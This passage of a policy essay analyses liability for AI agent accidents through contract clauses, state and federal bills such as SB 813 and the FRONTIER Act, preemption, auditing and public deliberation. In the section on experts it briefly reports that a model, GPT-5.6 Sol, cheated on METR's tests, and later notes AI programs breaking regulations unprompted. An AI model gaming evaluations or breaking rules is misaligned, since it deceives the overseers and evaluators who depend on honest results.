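His examples also do not show that contract alone is enough. American law makes the companies involved in a commercial rocket launch waive many claims against each other, but it also requires the launch company to have insurance or other money to cover claims by outsiders. People injured by COVID-19 vaccines lost most of their right to sue and had to rely on a federal programme that has paid very few claims. The launch rules are a better model for N's accident. D and B could limit what they owe each other, as long as N could still sue and somebody had the money to pay.

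### How statutes limit contracts

A legislature can refuse to enforce particular terms. California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. This matters to many AI customers because California law governs Anthropic's standard terms outside Europe.

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, goes further. One of its findings is that frontier developers routinely use business contracts to pass liability to companies with limited ability to test or safeguard the models. It responds with two rules:

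- Victims keep their remedies under the Act whatever a contract says about liability limits, arbitration, or which court or law applies.
- No one except another frontier developer can be made to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act.

If N's loss counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure, the Act applies, so D owes $300 million and cannot use the indemnity to take B's $40 million. If the Act does not apply and N wins an ordinary negligence claim, the indemnity may still bankrupt B. B is therefore unprotected in many accidents that are too small for the Act to cover but cause losses far larger than B can afford.

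The ban on indemnities would probably raise B's fee. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, B's promise to cover a $40 million loss saves D an average of $800,000 a year, which D might try to add to B's $2 million fee. B could still be better off, because it would pay a known amount instead of risking bankruptcy.

The rule on indemnities also needs an exception for insurance. Read literally, it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act, and that includes liability insurance policies. A court would probably try to avoid this reading because it would leave victims with less money, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding "except under an insurance policy".

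Arbitration might create another gap. The Act makes the indemnity unenforceable in the state's courts, but D could try to enforce it before an arbitrator elsewhere. The rule against compulsory arbitration would not prevent this, because it applies only to claims under the Act, and D's claim against B would arise under their contract. The drafters should say that no court or arbitrator may enforce the indemnity, although courts outside the state might not follow that instruction.

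For smaller accidents, a statute could limit a customer's indemnity to the amount of insurance the customer carries for it. If B had a $10 million policy, D could recover $10 million and B would keep its own assets. D would also have a reason to check the policy before selling B the agent.

### Contract clauses for changing models

B may sign a contract for one agent and be using a much more capable one six months later. It could ask for notice before D updates the model. OpenAI promises notice if an update materially reduces what the service does, and the customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave. But an update that made the agent better at breaking into networks would increase its abilities, so this clause might not apply. To help B, a clause would also have to cover new abilities and new tools. Its main drawback is delay. If D had to wait 30 days before every update,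 it would have to wait 30 days to fix a dangerous fault, so the clause needs an exception for urgent safety fixes.

Version pinning would let B keep using the version it had tested. Anthropic's main terms do not promise this. If each test cost $50,000 and D updated the agent six times a year, B would save $250,000 by testing one version instead of six. But an old version may lack new safeguards. If an update contains the precaution that halves the risk to N and B stays on the old version, N's expected loss is $3 million a year higher. D also has to pay to keep the old version running. A reasonable compromise would let B postpone ordinary updates for 90 days but not urgent safety fixes.

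D also needs a right to suspend the agent. Anthropic can suspend a customer for breaking the law or the usage policy, or if there is a risk to Anthropic's own services. OpenAI can do so to prevent what it calls a security emergency. N would benefit from a clause that expressly let D act when an agent endangered outsiders, whether or not B had broken a rule. Suppose a day's suspension would cost B $100,000, and D sees a 1 per cent chance that the agent is about to cause N's loss. Suspending it would prevent an expected loss of $3 million, even though 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false.

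Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension, which makes it easier for the company to act quickly but leaves the customer with the losses from false alarms. D could at least refund B's fees, which are about $5,500 a day. B should also be able to stop using the agent and stop paying for it if B discovers a danger. Under OpenAI's agreement, customers generally cannot cancel a minimum spending commitment.

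A renegotiation trigger requires the parties to reconsider their terms after a specified change. Mondaq's *Updating The Boilerplate And Post-Signature Governance* recommends a way to update the contract after major model changes, new regulations or expanded uses. D and B could disagree about which model changes are "major", so they could choose an event that is easier to verify, such as the agent gaining access to bank accounts. They also need to decide what happens if they cannot agree on new terms. Otherwise B might have to keep using the agent on terms that no longer suit B, or D might threaten to withdraw the agent unless B paid more. One solution is to keep the old terms and permissions for 60 days, after which either company can leave without penalty.

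Short contracts give both companies frequent chances to change the terms. Anthropic's standard contract is short in practice, because the customer can end it at any time and Anthropic can end it with 30 days' notice. But B would have trouble planning around an agent it could lose with a month's notice. If B spent $1 million connecting the agent to its systems, that would come to $200,000 a year over five years, but $1 million for a single year if D ended the contract after twelve months. B might then accept a worse indemnity at each renewal because it could not afford to leave.

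## Which bodies set the terms today

D and B can agree to almost any terms between themselves, but only a court or a legislature can set terms that bind N. In the European Union, one directive sets most of the product liability rules for every member state. The United States has no equivalent for AI, so the power to set terms is spread among many courts and legislatures, which private organisations and companies compete to influence.

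### Courts and the American Law Institute

If N sued D, a judge would decide whether D owed N a duty and which kinds of loss the law recognises. A jury would usually decide whether D had been careless and how much it should pay. The verdict would settle only N's case, and another jury could reach the opposite result on similar evidence about the same agent. Appellate courts set the rules that bind other courts, and each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's tort law.

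Judges who lack a precedent often turn to the American Law Institute, the private body that publishes the *Restatements*. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for artificial intelligence. Mark Geistfeld, the law professor who warned that strict liability can raise victims' insurance costs, leads the drafting and discusses drafts with advisers and interested members. A text becomes the Institute's official position only if its governing council and its members approve it. The Institute chooses its own members, who are mostly judges, practising lawyers and law professors.

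The result will be a set of "principles", which the Institute writes when there is too little settled law to restate. Principles are recommendations to legislatures as well as courts, and they bind nobody, even after approval. But a judge who was unsure whether N could recover its lost revenue might adopt the Institute's answer, and other judges might then follow.

### State legislatures

States have acted before Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier safety laws, and California's AB 316 has removed the defence that an AI system acted on its own. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that a federal draft from June 2026 took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's SB 53.

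A state may find it harder to run a technical programme than to pass a law. Illinois's new audit requirement comes with no explicit power to write detailed regulations, so auditors must work from phrases such as "generally accepted auditing standards". The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding, and thinks only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit would discourage a company from hiring a lenient one. If he is right, an audit law works better when victims can still sue.

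### California's SB 813

California considered giving audits a much larger role in lawsuits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which concerns independent verification organizations. These are private bodies that check AI systems with the government's approval. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and are independent of the companies they assess.

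A designated organisation could audit D's internal controls if D hired it. D could pay the market rate, but the fee could not depend on the result. The organisation would have to report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding. It could not make D fix anything, and D would not need an audit to develop or release a model. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

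The bill's treatment of liability changed several times, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show:

1. At first, certification was an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage. D could have defeated such a claim by proving that its model had a certificate at the time of the injury.
2. The next version created a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.
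3. Later versions dropped the presumption. Under the signed law, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Suppose N has a 40 per cent chance of proving that D was careless, which makes its $300 million claim worth $120 million on average. If the first version had covered all of N's losses, a certificate would have reduced the claim's value to zero. If the presumption had lowered N's chance to 25 per cent, the claim would have been worth $75 million. Under the signed law, D can show the jury its audit, and N can reply that the auditor was lenient or never tested whether the agent would break into other networks. Skipping the audit doesn't by itself make D liable.

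It may be unclear which audits count. A June 2026 version of the bill would have had a new commission publish both minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law requires the agency to publish criteria for the auditors and to convene working groups on "the identification of standards", but does not clearly require the agency to publish standards for the systems themselves. Until the agency does so, D and N could argue over whether D's audit followed a standard the law recognises.

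The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, wanted independent experts and academics to write standards because they could adapt quickly as the technology changed. Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it. McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the nation.

### Regulatory markets

The idea behind such laws comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

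To prevent accidents like N's, the government might set a maximum rate of unauthorised break-ins per million hours of agent use. One private regulator might stay under that limit by restricting agents' passwords, another by monitoring what agents do. The government would have to measure the outcome, but it would not have to understand every technique. Measuring outcomes is difficult for catastrophes, because a lenient regulator and a strict one could both go years without one.

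SB 813 adopts only part of this idea. It creates approved private auditors, but it does not set a required outcome or oblige anyone to hire them. A careless developer can therefore skip an audit, although a jury might question that decision.

Under the early versions of SB 813, a certificate would have defeated a claim, so developers would also have had an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. The signed law lets a jury decide how much weight to give an audit, which gives developers some reason to hire an auditor with a reputation for strictness. This is probably better, though developers also have less reason to pay for an audit that protects them less.

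### What Congress might displace

Congress can preempt state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). That December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue.

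In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which paired federal safety rules with a three-year ban on some state laws. Representative Erin Houchin supports the draft, arguing that fifty sets of state rules would hold American companies back against China (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Critics object that preemption can make federal law a maximum when it should be a minimum.

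In July, Obernolte introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The table compares it with the June draft, using the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and Bullock's account of the draft's wording. Some entries on liability are predictions, because no court has interpreted either text.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
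|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | New duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents |
| N's negligence claim | Expressly saved, as a common-law remedy | Probably saved, as a generally applicable law, but the bill does not mention tort |
| A state statute making developers strictly liable | Uncertain | Probably survives |
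| Duration | Three years | No expiry date |

The June draft protects ordinary tort claims more clearly, but it is a greater threat to new liability statutes. It preserves "common law remedies", and a statute like the ARCH Act, the model bill on catastrophic harm, is not common law. Such a statute would survive only if a court thought it did not regulate development, which the draft defines as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training and evaluation. A state law imposing strict liability for accidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation, would therefore be especially vulnerable.

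Bullock considers the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thinks its preemption would make it harmful overall. He would accept Congress displacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports if it replaced them with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this. A statute that makes D pay N after an accident does not require D to disclose, audit or report anything, so it should fall outside the preempted subjects. California's lawsuit against OpenAI should also survive, since unfair competition and public nuisance law apply to every kind of business.

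The bill's silence on tort is still a risk. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal ban on certain state "requirements" for medical devices blocked an injured patient's negligence and strict liability claims, because a tort duty is a requirement too. The FRONTIER Act also bars any state "requirement" on its listed subjects. If N argued that D should have published its test results, D could reply that N was asking for a state disclosure rule. N would have a good answer, because the bill preserves generally applicable requirements that do not target AI developers, and the duty of care applies to everyone. But adding a sentence to the bill such as "Nothing in this Act affects a claim for damages under state law" could prevent the argument.

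That sentence would also help states that want to adopt new rules of evidence. A state statute requiring D to keep activity logs and give them to victims would target AI developers, and D could call it a disclosure rule about catastrophic risk. The word "new" is another problem. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it was already in force. Developers would answer that the bill would have little need to mention enforcement if it left every existing law alone. The drafters should name the laws they mean to displace.

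The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so delay in Congress would benefit those who want to keep states from regaining their powers. States would regain them only if Congress passed another law, which a minority of senators or a president could often prevent. Under the June draft, states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress acted.

### What the FRONTIER Act would give victims

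The FRONTIER Act would give N better evidence but no new claim against D. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Loss of control of a model counts even if nobody is harmed. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. The reports would be confidential, so N might still not learn whose agent had attacked it. The bill should therefore require the developer to notify any victim it can identify.

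The bill is also much closer to a regulatory market than SB 813. It would make the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hire a licensed independent verification organization. The organization would propose its own methods, see unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

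A favourable report would not mean that D had taken reasonable care. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Hand test is whether D left out a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the break-in would cost N $1.2 billion and has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $24 million. If the agent produces $100 million a year in benefits, it passes the bill's test without further safeguards. But D would still be negligent if it left out the $2 million precaution that halves the risk, because the precaution would prevent $12 million of expected loss.

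The verifiers themselves would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. The immunity covers only catastrophic risks, for which the bill sets a property damage threshold of more than $1 billion. Oddly, then, N could not sue a careless verifier after a $1.2 billion break-in, because it had lost only money, but perhaps could after a $300 million one.

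There is a reasonable argument for some immunity. A verifier that earned $10 million from checking D could not insure against a $50 billion loss, and few organisations would take the work if they had to. But with immunity, the risk of losing its licence is almost the only thing that makes a verifier careful. If a verifier served all five developers covered by the rule and each paid the same, it would lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Capping the verifier's liability at a few times its fee would preserve some incentive to be careful without bankrupting it.

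The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable, and a federal court could set it aside. The government has already acted this fast without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public, according to Bullock. The Act would make its suspension procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

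### Companies as drafters

AI companies write their customers' contracts and also propose laws. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that would have given developers conditional immunity, but later disavowed the immunity provision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that regulators should treat frontier models somewhat as they treat aircraft, requiring outside tests and having the power to block a release.

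Anthropic published a framework alongside his essay. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would require developers to engage an independent evaluator, who would see an unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would generally be free to publish criticism. These terms would improve on those under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI the right to block some of METR's conclusions.

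Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, the AEGIS Act, which includes thresholds for coverage, court-ordered suspension and preemption of state law. The company says the draft does not absolve firms of liability, but that statement protects N less than a clause in the statute would. A bill can leave developers liable in principle while preempting the state law N would need to sue. The question for AEGIS, as for the FRONTIER Act, is therefore whether its text preserves claims for damages under state law, including those that new state statutes create.

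A judge is less likely than a cabinet secretary to use a suspension to punish a company for its politics. But a court may be slower to act, and a judge would depend on experts to explain the danger.

Any company that drafts its own regulation can write it to its own advantage. Anthropic knows more about frontier models than almost any legislator, which makes its drafts useful, but it can choose thresholds that suit its size, duties it already fulfils and preemption that removes the state laws it likes least. Legislators can reduce this problem by asking rival companies and injured people's lawyers to criticise the same text. SB 813 similarly requires its working groups to include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

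### Speed, information and public control

| Body | Speed | Access to technical information | How the public can remove or overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges and juries | Often years for each case | Can order D to produce records, but only after someone sues | Legislatures can change the rule for later cases; voters elect or retain judges in many states, but not federal judges |
| American Law Institute | Usually several years for each project | Members' legal expertise, advisers and published evidence | Voters cannot remove its members, but courts and legislatures can ignore its work |
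| State legislatures | Months to years | Hearings and developers' published documents | Elections and, in some states, ballot measures; Congress can preempt their laws |
| Congress | Often years | Hearings, subpoenas and federal agencies | Elections; the president can veto its bills |
| Commerce Department, under the FRONTIER Act | 180 days for the main rules; emergency orders apply at once | Confidential incident reports and unredacted assessments | Voters choose the president, who can dismiss the secretary; courts and Congress can overrule both |
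| Independent verification organizations | A report at least every six months under the FRONTIER Act | Unredacted records under that bill; whatever the client agrees to show under SB 813 | Only indirectly, through the agency that approves them |
| Companies | Days or weeks for contract terms | The most of any body | Customers can sometimes leave; courts and legislatures can refuse to enforce their terms |

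California can pass a law within a year, but SB 813 gives the agency almost sixteen months after signing to publish its criteria. The Commerce Department's access to information would be useful only if it had people who could interpret it. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the department's AI centre and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. Bullock thinks the federal government has far more capacity for this work than any state, but notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety.

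### Congress after the November elections

The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went instead to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on it and said Congress could combine the pieces into one bill for a vote in December.

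Bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. They plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and strengthen consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are liable, but EconoTimes reports no specific bill. They could start from existing texts, including the AI LEAD Act, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

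Trahan negotiated the June draft, which would restrict the states, and later released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A future bill could combine the two, with federal rules on audits and incident reports in exchange for a federal right to compensation. This might be better for N than present law, even if it displaced some state statutes. But if Congress passed the limits on states first and left liability for later, N would have to rely on whatever state claims the first law had preserved.

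## Whether experts or the public should decide

The bodies that could set liability terms already mix experts and the public. A jury of citizens hears expert witnesses, and an elected legislature can delegate a decision to a technical agency. The terms for N's accident still depend on who makes the final decision. Someone must decide whether D pays even if it took reasonable care and whether D's agent was capable of breaking into a well-defended network, and different people may be better at deciding each question.

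### The case for experts

Experts know more about the facts. METR's staff noticed when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, which a legislator who saw only the score would have missed.

Experts can also act faster. An agency with technical staff might change a threshold in a few months, whereas a legislature can take years to pass a bill.

Experts may also be less likely to panic. After a frightening accident, voters might demand terms they would later regret, such as a ban on all AI agents in payments work. Opinion polls show little sign of this so far. In March 2026, 55 per cent of adults polled by Quinnipiac University (2026) expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, the figure was 53 per cent, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a difference within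 the margin of error. But that attack killed nobody, and an accident that killed hundreds might change opinion much more.

Finally, experts can be more consistent. An agency that handles every break-in can compare N's case with the others, whereas a jury usually sees only one. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with mock jurors.

### What mock jurors agree on

Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each read ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company and won $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in some cases, the severity of the injury, which produced 28 versions. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another used the same scale to rate how severely the company deserved to be punished,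 and a third set punitive damages in dollars.

The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and treating the middle answer as the verdict. They repeated the process and measured the correlation between one set of verdicts and another, where 1 means the two sets moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated.

| What the simulated juries decided | Typical correlation between two sets of juries |
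|---|---|
| How outrageous the conduct was | 0.87 |
| How severely to punish it | 0.89 |
| How many dollars to award | 0.42 |

Respondents ranked the cases in nearly the same order whether they were rich or poor, young or old, male or female, or black, white or Hispanic, though women were slightly more severe than men. They disagreed about dollar amounts because they had no guide to how severe a punishment a given sum was. In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, but the simulated juries' awards ranged from about $500,000 to $15 million, even after excluding the most extreme 5 per cent.

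In a follow-up study of more than 3,000 people in more than 500 mock juries, Kahneman and colleagues found that deliberation made large awards larger and small awards smaller. Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues (2002) report in *Punitive Damages* that the amount the plaintiff requested influenced jurors, who also tended to ignore judges' instructions.

Jurors can also mix up separate questions. *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (Greene, 2021) describes experiments in which mock jurors used the severity of an injury to decide whether the defendant was liable, and the defendant's bad conduct to decide the damages. Because N lost $300 million, a jury might be more likely to call D careless than if the same agent had taken $300,000.

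There are several reasons to be cautious about the main experiment. Its participants read brief summaries instead of sitting through a trial, and judges can reduce a real jury's award. Exxon paid for the study while appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, although the researchers state that the company is not responsible for their conclusions. Neil Vidmar of Duke Law School later disputed the 2002 book's tort reform claims. An analysis of real punitive awards also found a fairly orderly pattern on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the differences between large sums. Sunstein and colleagues accept that finding but reply that companies have to pay in ordinary dollars.

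The experiment is most relevant to awards with no market price, such as compensation for distress or the punitive damages that Weil proposes. It is less relevant to N's stolen money, because bank records show how much the thieves took.

The results also don't support taking the whole decision away from the public. Under one of the researchers' proposals, jurors would rate how much punishment a company deserved, and a formula based on a large sample of citizens would turn the rating into dollars. In the typical case, this method cut the error in estimating the community's view by more than half. A simpler change would be to use larger juries. When the simulated juries grew from 12 to 30 members, the correlation for dollar awards rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

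### The case for democratic decision

Technical knowledge does not answer some of the main questions about liability. An economist can calculate that $3 million a year of expected loss remains after D takes its $2 million precaution, but that does not settle whether D or N should bear the loss. Similarly, a security engineer cannot work out how much compensation a patient should receive when strangers have read her medical records.

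Another principle is that people who bear a risk should have a say in it. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* applies this to nuclear weapons and argues that no single country can govern them democratically because their use would affect people everywhere. The same is true of AI agents to a lesser degree. If D's agent broke into a payments network in Kenya, the victims would have had no vote on the American law that limited their claims. Giving everyone in the world a vote on D's liability isn't practical, but a legislature can at least hear from foreign victims.

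The political scientist Robert Dahl made a broader case against rule by experts in his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. By guardianship he means permanent rule by a minority with superior knowledge and virtue, as Plato recommended. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from the book, argues roughly as follows:

1. Decisions about nuclear weapons require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. For example, someone must decide how great a risk of war is acceptable for the sake of deterring an enemy.
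2. Technical specialists have no special moral competence, and their training may even dull their moral sense.
3. Specialists are also unreliable guides to policy on factual matters. Each knows a narrow field, no science covers everything that a policy depends on, and their conclusions often rest on untested assumptions about how the world works.
4. Most important decisions involve uncertain outcomes and a trade-off between different values. Experts have no correct answer to such choices.
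5. Rulers whom nobody can remove are likely to put their own interests before the public good.
6. The people should therefore govern, and experts should work for them.

Dahl illustrates the third step with the American decision to put several independently targeted warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder, as critics relying on common sense had predicted. Dahl also notes that in 1982 the North American air defence command's warning centre still lacked a reliable emergency power supply.

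His fourth step uses an experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that will kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But when the researchers described the same choice differently, most people preferred the gamble. Sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones.

These examples show that experts make mistakes, but not that the public would have done better. Few citizens would have thought to ask about the warning centre's power supply. Dahl also cites a review which found that expertise adds little to the accuracy of forecasts. That is a good reason to be careful with an expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. It is less relevant to whether a model can break into a test network, because a tester can check that by running the model.

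Experts are not reliably calm either. Dahl quotes the mathematician John Kemeny, who chaired the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, complaining that emotion had influenced the judgement of even very distinguished scientists.

### Delegation and guardianship

Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* rejects Dahl's argument, arguing that governing well requires virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Even if this is true, a society would need a way to find these people and to remove them if they turned out badly. Dahl thinks no authoritarian government has managed this.

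A better reply is that most of what Dahl says is right but doesn't apply to a technical agency. Dahl distinguishes guardianship from delegation. Guardians hold power permanently, and the people can recover it only by revolution. An agency holds power lent by a legislature, which can change the agency's instructions or abolish it. If Congress let the Commerce Department decide which models were dangerous enough for strict liability, the department's staff would be experts working for the people, as Dahl recommends, rather than guardians.

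This reply succeeds against the general argument, but it depends on whether the public could take the power back. If it couldn't, delegation can become close to guardianship without anyone intending it. Congress would usually need both chambers and the president's signature to overrule the department, and it would also need to know that something was wrong. If only the department and the developers had seen the test results, legislators might learn that a threshold was too lenient only after an agent had robbed a network like N.

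### Polls on AI liability

If the public should decide, it matters what the public wants. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives the exact wording of a question on AI liability. Demand Progress is a campaign group, and the polling firm Bullfinch Group conducted the survey in September 2025. It asked which of two statements about "liability protections for AI companies" came closest to the respondent's own opinion:

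- 59 per cent chose the statement that "individuals who face adverse consequences" from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" by AI systems "should be able to hold AI developers and/or deployers liable for damages".
- 20 per cent chose the statement that "Congress should protect AI companies from liability" if their services "cause unintended harm", with the example of "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon".
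- 21 per cent were unsure.

The wording favours the first statement, because only the second mentions a weapon. It is also hard to tell from the answers which terms people want. Someone who chose the first statement might support negligence or strict liability, and the phrase "developers and/or deployers" leaves open whether the developer or the deployer should pay.

Other polls have similar problems. AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports that 73 per cent of voters think AI companies should be liable for harms from the technology they create. The institute is an advocacy group, and its summary figure does not distinguish between careful and careless companies. The Illinois poll in which 90 per cent opposed exempting AI companies also came from an advocacy group. Together, these polls are decent evidence that most people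 oppose broad immunity, but poor evidence of their views on the other terms a drafter has to settle.

A more useful question would describe the choice the drafter faces: "An AI company took every reasonable precaution, but its system still caused a loss to a business that had never dealt with it. Who should bear the loss?" Pollsters could then ask the same people about a careless company and compare the answers.

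Polls about who should make the rules depend even more on the options:

| Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | 52 per cent want the federal government to take the lead, 15 per cent the states, and 33 per cent are unsure |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | 54 per cent give the tech industry a great deal of responsibility, 51 per cent the federal government and 39 per cent the states |
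| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 74 per cent do not trust the leaders of AI companies |

The middle row comes from Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Someone could, without contradiction, give the industry a great deal of responsibility and distrust the people who run it, since responsibility might mean a duty to behave well rather than a right to write the rules. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 per cent of voters in a Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. This suggests that many people would let experts decide, as long as the experts answered to elected officials.

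Many of these opinions may not be firmly held. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,241 people answered the same survey twice, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell only from 42 to 39 per cent. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, so many people had changed their answers, some becoming more negative and others less.

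### Asking people after they have learned more

Public deliberation tries to address this by giving people information and time before they answer. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions of how AI chatbots should behave. Participants heard from experts and answered questions before and after the discussions. This shows that a large deliberative poll on AI is feasible, but it did not cover who pays for accidents, and an AI company helped to organise it.

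A cheaper method is to brief people individually. In an August 2025 questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents, for example, that some AI programs had broken regulations without being instructed to, and that some had accidentally treated groups unfairly. Such a briefing can steer people as well as inform them, so developers and victims' advocates should both review it before respondents read it.

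A legislature could use the same approach for liability. It could invite 300 randomly chosen citizens to study N's accident, hear D's case and N's, and then answer privately. The jury experiments suggest having them rate or rank harms before choosing dollar amounts, and using the median answer of the whole group instead of asking small groups to agree. The result would be most useful for questions such as how much a patient should receive for the release of medical records. It would not bind the legislature, but legislators who chose a much lower figure would have to explain why.

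### Industry influence on experts and legislators

Many experts on frontier AI depend on the companies they assess. They may need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, be paid by the developer, or hope to work there later. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* notes that, under Anthropic's draft federal bill, AI companies might pay the evaluators who judge whether a model is too dangerous to operate.

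Government experts can have conflicts of interest as well. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) points out that President Trump asked David Sacks, an AI investor serving as his AI adviser, to help write a national policy that would be "minimally burdensome". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, quickly released its own proposal to Congress.

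Money also influences legislatures. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, became a top target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress and lost. The industry's opposition may not have decided the election, but it may still make other legislators reluctant to attract the same attention.

Bores's new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. Majorities in both parties may want stricter rules, but AI came last of the 13 issues voters said they cared about. This low priority gives companies an advantage. Suppose a liability cap would save five developers $40 million a year each and cost 100 million households an average of $2 a year. Each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly any household would have reason to learn that the cap exists.

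Senator Hawley wants to keep AI companies from writing the rules at all, according to MeriTalk. That would remove a conflict of interest, but legislators would still need information that only the companies have. It seems better to let companies give evidence in public but not choose who evaluates it. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that an agency would use to hire and assign evaluators, so that no developer could reward a lenient one.

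Capture is therefore a problem for both sides, although it may be easier to notice in a legislature. Voters can look up which legislators voted for a liability cap and who donated to them, but few people would notice if an assessor made a test slightly too easy to pass.

### Dividing the decisions

One way to settle the dispute is to let elected bodies decide questions of value and experts decide questions of fact. The table applies this division to the main decisions about N's accident.

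| Decision | Question of value | Question of fact | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Should D or N bear the $50 million that B owes but does not have? | Can D or B prevent a break-in more cheaply? | Legislature, after hearing experts |
| Standard | Should D or N bear losses that reasonable care does not prevent? | How does each standard affect safety and innovation? | Legislature, with juries to apply a standard of reasonable care |
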